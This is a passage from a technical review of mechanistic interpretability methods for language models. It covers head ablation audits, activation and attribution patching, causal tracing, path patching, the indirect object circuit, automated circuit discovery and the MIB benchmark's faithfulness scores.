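|---|---|---|---|
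| Facilitating | near 1 | near 1 | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | near 0 | near 0 | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

The study applied this method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On grammar questions, 63.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and 25.6% did so for facilitation. On mathematics, the shares were 39.0% and 52.6%. Switching heads on and off had the effects expected from their scores, but this check used the same fitted gates that had produced the scores.

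The roles were much less stable across the ten random seeds. On the grammar questions in Llama-3.2-3B, 67.9% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but only 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Mathematics was more stable, at 75.1% and 24.6%. Redundant heads would produce this pattern, because if two heads can do the same job, the pressure towards 0 removes one of them at random. A single fit therefore finds one set of heads that is enough for the task, but it doesn't show that the remaining heads are irrelevant. At most 1.3% of heads were interfering in every fit, so claims that a particular head harms performance also need repeated fits. Closing a gate also sets the head's output to zero, so the method has all the problems of zero ablation.

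### An audit of head ablation on GPT-2 small

The errors so far concern what an ablation means. A more basic error is failing to perform the intended ablation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) reports that in existing code for ablating heads, the command to zero a head did not zero any particular head.

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. The code zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication, when each number could already contain contributions from all 12 heads. The correct version zeroes the head's 64 numbers before the multiplication.

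Huang compared the two versions on a small test of induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. The model reads four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no head in common. The faulty code runs without an error message and produces a plausible ranking, so a researcher would not notice the fault from its output.

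Using the corrected version, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, dividing its probability by about 1.5. She compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051. No set in either group had as large an average effect as the chosen five, giving a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for each comparison.

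The five heads clearly matter for copying, but ablating them could harm performance on almost any task, because four of them are in the first two layers. Huang therefore tested the same ablations on simple additions. GPT-2 small got 0% of these right, and accuracy can't fall below zero. Measured by accuracy, ablating any head would have looked harmless on addition, so the five heads would have seemed specific to copying because of a floor effect. Accuracy on the copying task has a ceiling effect, because the model starts at 99.5% and can lose a lot of confidence before its top choice changes.

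Huang used log-probability for the comparison because it can fall in both situations. The five heads' average effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on addition, so ablating them also lowered log-probability on addition by about 0.27. Random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun with 500 examples per task, which she had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference was 0.056 and the p-value was 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the heads did pass the test (p = 0.001).

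For GPT-2 small, the audit supports the claim that these heads affect copying but gives little evidence that they are specific to it. Log-probability solves the scoring problem, but addition is still a poor comparison task for a model that can't add. A lower score on addition may only mean that the model has become worse at predicting that a number comes next. A second task that the model performs moderately well would be a better test. Huang also used only zero ablation, so spoofing probably accounts for some of the 0.412.

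The checks behind these conclusions are cheap, and any head-ablation study could include them:

- Test the code on a small model. Only the chosen head's numbers should change, and removing the intervention should restore the original output exactly.
- Use a continuous score and report where the baseline stands, so that readers can spot a floor or a ceiling.
- Choose heads on one set of examples and measure their effects on another.
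- Compare them with random heads, including random heads from the same layers. Huang reused effects that she had already measured, so this needed no extra runs of the model.
- Test a second task before calling a head specific to the first.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) is hard to interpret because it did not compare its ablations with the removal of randomly chosen heads. The study zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model. The intact 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved 16 without the heads linked to reasoning, 16 without a group linked to the original model, and 15 without a group linked to trivia questions. Park and colleagues suggest that some heads interfere with the model's reasoning. But luck is at least as plausible,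 because the model samples its answers at random and all three ablations raised the score by nearly the same amount. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the trivia group reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. This looks like general breakdown, and removing random heads would have shown how easily the model breaks.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

Researchers often ablate a head because its attention pattern suggests a role. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well such patterns predict behaviour, and whether the heads that show them cause it. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of brackets. On the training data, a model could get the right answers either by checking that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking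 that they were properly nested. They then tested the models on strings like "))((", where the counts match but the nesting fails.

Some attention heads tracked nesting on the training data. At the end of the string, their attention pattern separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings.

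To test whether the heads also caused models to apply the nesting rule, Li and colleagues ablated them by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Models with heads that always attended to the violations became worse at applying the rule, as expected. A more common type of head switched between violations and other positions depending on how the string ended, and models with these heads became better at applying the rule. Ablating heads one at a time, or replacing them with a mean, gave the same result. The second type of head therefore predicts that a model will apply the rule, even though it makes the model worse at doing so.

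The team also trained 79 language models to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but ablating the heads that showed this pattern had almost no effect.

In the bracket models, the ablation that had large effects on the new strings lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the loss on familiar data but not on unusual data. They did not test this explanation directly. Whether or not it is right, an ablation with no effect on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a head does nothing.

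## Copying activations from one run to another

An ablation removes all the information a component carries about the prompt, including information irrelevant to the question under study. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher replaces the component's activation with its activation from a run on a second prompt. If the two prompts differ in a single fact, the replacement changes only what depends on that fact.

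### The patching procedure

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, demonstrates the method on GPT-2 small's name task:

1. Write two prompts with the same number of tokens that differ in one fact. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer.
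2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers respond.
5. Record the metric again, then repeat step 4 for the next component.

Researchers usually report how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closes:

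$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the patch. The recovery is then (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference at its corrupted value, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Recovery can also fall outside this range. For example, it is −0.1 if a patch lowers the difference to −3.6. If the clean and corrupted values are close, the formula divides by a small number and the recovery becomes very noisy.

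Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, restoring the stream at the one word that differs between the prompts brought back the clean answer. After layers 7 and 8, restoring it worked only at the final position. The results at the earliest and latest layers had to come out that way, because the prompts differ only at that word and the model's answer comes from the final position. But the experiment also showed that the information moves from one position to the other over only about two layers, without passing through any position in between.

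Software researchers have recently used the same method on code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote three versions each of 45 short Python functions. In one version, the code agrees with the function's name and comments. In the other two, a small change to either the code or the wording, such as replacing "even" with "odd", makes them conflict. For all four models tested, each change keeps the token count the same, so later positions still line up. In these models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, the important positions were the changed words in early layers and the end of the prompt in late layers. A few tokens in between also mattered in the middle layers, unlike in Nanda's example.

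Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. Neither finds components that only prepare the model to name a place, because the model needs those equally for both prompts.

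The choice of corrupted prompt can affect which heads patching finds. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the answer from Mary to John and also moves it from second place to first. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" changes the answer to John but keeps it in second place. Patching with the first corrupted prompt will detect a head that only tracks the order of the names, but patching with the second will not.

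### Denoising and noising

The procedure above is called denoising. It copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient for the model's behavior. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary.

As in the earlier two-head example, only denoising detects the heads when either one is enough (an OR), and only noising detects them when both are needed (an AND). A head with a large effect under denoising and a small one under noising therefore probably has a backup. A small effect under denoising and a large one under noising suggests that the head depends on something else that the corrupted prompt also disrupts.

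Running both tests is worthwhile but can still miss components. Suppose the model answers correctly if heads A and B both work, or if head C works. Denoising only A doesn't restore the correct answer because B is still corrupted, and noising only A doesn't prevent it because C still works. The researcher has to patch A together with another head to see its role.

Denoising generally finds too few components, and noising generally finds too many. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with prompts that differ as little as possible, which reduces both problems.

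### Causal tracing of factual recall

In one of the best-known uses of denoising, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They called their version causal tracing. It needs only one prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the three runs:

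- In the clean run, the researcher records the probability of the right answer, "Paris".
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", and records the probability again.
- In the restoration run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one token and layer.

The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings, enough to destroy most of the information about the subject. For MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent layers at once. The probability of the right answer recovered most when they restored early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They concluded that the model retrieves the fact there. Edits to the model's weights also worked best at that token.

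Restoring a hidden state also changes what every later MLP and attention layer computes. In follow-up work, the researchers held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring the state. Any recovery that remained could not have come through those MLP layers.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Adding noise saves the work of writing a matched prompt, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether this affects the results. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, either adding noise to the subject or replacing it with the other prompt's subject. With noise, the effect of the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak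 was two to five times as high as the one with a replaced subject, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak.

They also looked for 13 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small's name task. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured probability, they found six of the 13 with each kind of corruption, but at most four of those heads were the same.

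Attention patterns may explain why noise gives different results. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name to the output give it 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers swapped the names in the prompt, these heads attended to the new right answer in the same way. With noise, they gave 0.26 of their attention to the right name and 0.21 to the repeated one. Restoring the earlier heads that normally direct this attention gave a recovery of 1.04 after a name swap but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had damaged more than the information about which name was repeated, and the patch could not repair the rest. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever a suitable matched prompt exists.

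The choice of metric also affects the results. In the factual experiment with replaced subjects, patching the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of patching the middle subject tokens when the metric was probability, but only 1.22 times when it was the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had less effect than the middle ones on the logit difference. The claim that factual recall happens at the last subject token therefore depends partly on measuring probability.

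Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. After a name swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One head known to suppress the right name had an effect of −0.022, just short of the detection threshold of −0.027. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such lower limit, did detect the head.

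Restoring several layers together also sharpened the peak in the factual experiment. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the largest effect from restoring 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers at once was 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the effects from restoring them one at a time. The layers may do something jointly that none can do alone, or restoring a block may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the layers. Either way, the effect can be attributed only to the block as a whole. Zhang and Nanda advise patching one layer at a time first, which shows how much of the peak appears without restoring layers together.

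Even the choice of which word to corrupt changes which heads patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the answer when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, almost every combination of methods found all three.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes one run of the model for every component, on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let $f(a)$ be the metric in the corrupted run when a component's activation is set to $a$. For a small change, a function is close to a straight line, so

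$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation increases. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The change in activation is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. To estimate the effects of noising, the researcher takes the gradient in the clean run instead.

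Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. The researcher therefore needs only two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together need about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda puts the speed-up at roughly 30,000 times. He admits that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then examine only the important heads position by position. For single neurons, the saving is hard to get any other way because there are so many activations to patch. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter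 Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

### Where the estimate fails

The linear approximation works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes a lot at once and the model's normalization steps respond nonlinearly.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, focused on false negatives, which are components that matter but receive a low estimate. A researcher can remove false positives by running exact patching on the top-ranked components, but components ranked too low are never retested. They identified two common causes of false negatives.

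A linear estimate of a patch's effect can be far too small when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and scores the first 6 higher than the second. Softmax then gives the first position a weight of 0.9975. If a patch changes the score difference to −6, the weight drops to 0.0025, a fall of 0.995. But the softmax curve is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is only 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03.

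The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.6 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.4. If the linear estimate overstates the effect through the later layer by 25%, that effect is estimated as −2.0. The two estimates then sum to zero, and the neuron appears to have no effect.

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. To handle saturated attention, it recomputes the softmax exactly after each patch and uses the linear estimate only for later steps. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the heads together. To handle cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves the 2.0, so the neuron no longer looks irrelevant. This takes one extra backward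 pass per layer, and the averaged score no longer shows whether the component helps or harms.

### More accurate estimates

Another way to handle curvature is to measure the slope at more than one point. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points on the line between the two activations and multiplies the average by the change in activation. With enough points this gives the exact effect, because the average slope times the distance equals the total change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the next term of the Taylor series:

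$$\delta \cdot \nabla f + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Researchers can also split the change in activation into several steps and apply the formula to each.

They compared the estimates with exact patching for the five components with the largest true effects in each task. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

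| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

On the name task in GPT-2 and Llama, curvature explains most of the error, and using several steps removes it, but on the factual prompts the extra steps barely change the errors. This is unexpected because both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M, raising the number of points in integrated gradients from 10 to 35 still left the error at about 18%. Something other than curvature may be contributing to the error, such as a mismatch between what the exact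 patch changes and what the gradient measures.

The compute needed to correct the estimates is also a problem. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for each second-order step and ten for integrated gradients with 10 points, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task for an 8-billion-parameter model. Exact patching needs one forward pass per head and has no approximation error. By these counts, patching the heads exactly seems better than correcting their estimates one by one.

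A useful fix has to keep the main advantage of attribution patching, which is that it covers all components at once. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the backward pass to treat some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization steps. This makes the backward signal less noisy, and the method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. On 100 prompts from the name task, its estimates for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. One very bad estimate for an important layer can greatly lower a correlation, so the 0.006 does not mean that every ordinary estimate was useless.

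The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, perhaps partly because the method holds the attention weights constant. Some heads matter because they change where a later head attends, and the method does not count that effect. The researcher also has to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine quick estimates with some exact patches. In each layer of Gemma-2-9B that they tested, they patched 256 of the 14,336 MLP neurons exactly. Some were the neurons with the largest estimates, and the rest were a sample spread across high and low estimates. They then added the median error in that sample to the estimate for every neuron they hadn't patched. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.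 Both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the improvement is mostly in the estimates for less important ones.

The correction has to be calculated from a representative sample. Calculating it from the largest estimates alone raised the error in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were also unreliable. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B.

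For most studies, the practical approach is to rank the components by attribution patching and then patch the top-ranked ones to measure their effects exactly. To check for missed components, Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining ones. If no group has much effect, the ranking is unlikely to have missed a component with a large effect.

### The same position at two stages of training

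Most patching studies examine a fully trained model, but a component's role can change during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested the saved checkpoints of the Pythia models on the name task. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 31.7% of prompts, with an average logit difference of −0.753. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving throughout this period.

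At both stages, the researchers patched the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 3 to 5. They took the new activation from a matched prompt with a third name in that position, such as "Mary and John ... Alice". They also tried replacing the activation with a random vector of the same length, and did the same at three other positions. The table shows how much each patch changed the logit difference:

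| Position and replacement | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention, matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second mention, random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention, random vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| The other name, random vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first mention, random vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

Early in training, the activation at the second mention pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so replacing it helps. By the end, the model depends on that activation to get the right answer. The effect of patching doesn't change sign at any other position. The random vector has almost the same effect as the matched activation, so the effect comes from losing the original information rather than from anything in the third name, which makes patching here much like an ablation.

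The reversal also appears in the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. In OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, the patch changed the logit difference by only +0.045 early in training but by −5.137 at the end. Accuracy also fell below 50% early in training in all nine additional 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs the researchers checked.

The patch replaces everything in the residual stream at that position, so it cannot identify which components cause the reversal. Using further interventions, Dahiya and Blondin found a group of heads that copy the repeated name to the output early in training, before the model has learned to suppress it. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the head that contributes most to the suppression places 93% of its attention on the second mention, up from less than 1% at step 2,000.

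Copying that head's final weights into the early model, without changing anything else, raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849. The fully trained model reaches 3.790. If the early model is treated as the corrupted run and the trained model as the clean one, the recovery is 0.35. The same experiment gave a recovery of 0.68 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.41 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so changes elsewhere in the network must account for the rest of the improvement.

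## Tracing connections and testing circuits

Activation patching can show that a head matters without showing which later components use its output. Path patching tests those connections one at a time. Researchers can use the results to propose a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a task. They can then check whether the circuit works without the rest of the model.

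### Path patching

Every head reads the residual stream, which is a sum, so a researcher can change one term for only one head. Suppose head B reads $a + r$, where $a$ is the output of an earlier head A and $r$ is everything else in the stream. To test the connection from A to B, the researcher gives B the sum $a' + r$, with $a'$ taken from a run on another prompt. Every other component still receives $a$, whereas ordinary activation patching would change $a$ for all of them.

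Wang and colleagues introduced the method for GPT-2 small's name task. Their second prompt was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Testing one connection takes three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt with A's output from the second prompt, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record what B receives.
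3. Run the original prompt again, replacing only B's input with the recorded one. Let everything after B respond, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 recomputes the MLP layers between A and B, so the tested path includes any route through them. Later work often tests edges instead, which are direct connections between two components.

B can be the final logits or one of an attention head's three inputs. The head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position to compute how much to attend to each one, and it moves information from the value vectors at those positions. Patching only the path from A into the query shows whether A affects where the head attends.

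Several surveys, including *Unboxing the Black Box*, present path patching as a way to study how components affect each other. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of paths. GPT-2 small has too many paths to test them all. In each of its 12 layers, a path can skip attention or pass through one of 12 heads, and then skip the MLP layer or pass through it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths from input to output.

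### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues called the name task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object in "John gave a drink to Mary". They worked backwards from the answer. By patching each head's path to the logits, they found three heads in the last few layers that strongly push the output towards the right name and two that push it away.

They then tested what the three helpful heads do. They passed the vector for a name through each head's learned matrices, as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the same name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So these heads copy whatever name they attend to. The next question was why they attend to "Mary", and patching the paths into their queries identified four earlier heads. Repeating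 the process gave a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first mention |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to that next word and send the same signal by another route |
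| S-inhibition heads (4) | At the end of the prompt, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Copy the name if the regular name movers are ablated |

The circuit amounts to a short algorithm that finds the names, discards the repeated one, and outputs the other. It consists of 26 attention heads, but these are only part of the mechanism, because the model cannot do the task without its MLP layers. Removing the first MLP layer hurts performance badly, and so does removing all the later ones together. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer intact in their tests.

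### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing activations with their means over the prompts with three unrelated names. Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's average logit difference, $F(C)$, is to the full model's, $F(M)$. The circuit's average was about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit components. Imagine one that contains the name movers but none of their backups. It does the task well until a researcher removes the name movers from both the circuit and the full model. The full model then falls back on its backups, and the circuit fails. Completeness therefore requires that for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

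$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ ablated". A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so researchers can test only some of them.

Minimality requires that no head in the circuit is superfluous. For each head, there must be some set $K$ such that ablating the head in addition to $K$ clearly changes $F$. The set matters here too, because ablating a backup head by itself does almost nothing.

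The circuit did considerably better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. The work, done in 2022 on a model that was already three years old, took a great deal of manual effort.

### Automated discovery

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP layers, input and output, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Three kinds of algorithm now search such graphs.

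ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with the whole graph and removes edges, working from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. It removes the edge for the rest of the search if the change is below a chosen threshold, and restores it otherwise. This takes at least one run of the model per edge. The search order affects the result when two edges can do the same job, because ACDC removes whichever one it reaches first and then has to keep the other.

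Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to edges. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_v M$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$. As with single components, three passes through the model score every edge. A variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, often with five points. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges, so one set of scores gives circuits of any size.

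The third approach learns a mask, with a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for each edge. During the search, each edge carries a mixture of its own activation and an ablated one, in proportions set by $m$. Gradient descent adjusts all the values of $m$ together to keep the model's predictions unchanged while making the values as small as possible. The edges with high final values form the circuit. Causal Head Gating, described earlier, does something similar for whole heads. A mask can account for how edges interact, but learning one needs far more memory.

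### The circuit track of MIB

Most new discovery methods came with their own tests, which made the methods hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides common tasks and scores in two tracks, one for circuits and one for causal variables.

The tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A circuit is meaningful only if the model is reasonably good at the task, so GPT-2 small is tested only on the name task. The public leaderboard scores submissions on a hidden test set.

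MIB measures faithfulness on a scale from an empty circuit to the full model:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. The formula has the same form as the recovery formula in activation patching. Wang and colleagues did not subtract the empty circuit's score. If the full model scores 3 and the empty circuit scores −3, a circuit that scores 1.5 gets 50% on their scale and 75% on MIB's.

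The benchmark computes $f$ for circuits that contain 0.1% to 100% of the edges and combines the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, so it rewards finding components that help performance. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards matching the full model, including the components that hurt performance. If $f$ were 1.3 at every size, CPR would be 1.3, better than the full model's 1, but CMD would be 0.3, worse than the ideal of 0.

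The table gives some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | ARC easy, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
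| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | not run |

Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG over inputs as the best method on average, but its lead over plain EAP in CMD is small. Across all 11 combinations of task and model, the published scores average 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP. The whole lead comes from the name task in Qwen, and EAP is slightly ahead when that combination is excluded.

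Exact patching does badly on Qwen, even though it measures the effect of each edge without approximation. This may partly be because the team ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. But even with more examples, it would still test edges one at a time, while how good a circuit is depends on what happens when thousands of edges are missing together.

CMD gives little weight to small circuits because those with up to 5% of the edges take up only a twentieth of the horizontal axis. A method could fail completely at all those sizes and still score below 0.1. Since researchers usually want circuits at least that small, the curve itself is more informative than its area.

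MIB also includes a small model trained to implement a known circuit for the name task. EAP-IG over activations was best at distinguishing the circuit's true edges from the rest, with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG over inputs scored 0.71, below plain EAP's 0.73.

### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on how they measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the measurement and kept the circuit the same:

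- Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score. With ablation at specific token positions, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, the median was well over 100%.
- Replacing activations with ones from a random prompt, instead of a mean, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit, also lowered it.
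- Computing the mean over more prompts raised it.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing for each prompt first.

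The example also shows that a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on either prompt. The real circuit's scores vary widely between prompts too. A few are in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts is close to zero. An average of 87% is therefore weak evidence that the circuit explains the model's answer to any particular prompt.

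A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why no single type of ablation is correct. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This edge counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the position information and breaks the model, but not when its activation is replaced with one from another input, which changes nothing. ACDC and two other algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model and a similar one. Miller and colleagues found that all three recovered the circuit perfectly once they defined the reference circuit using the same type of ablation as the search.

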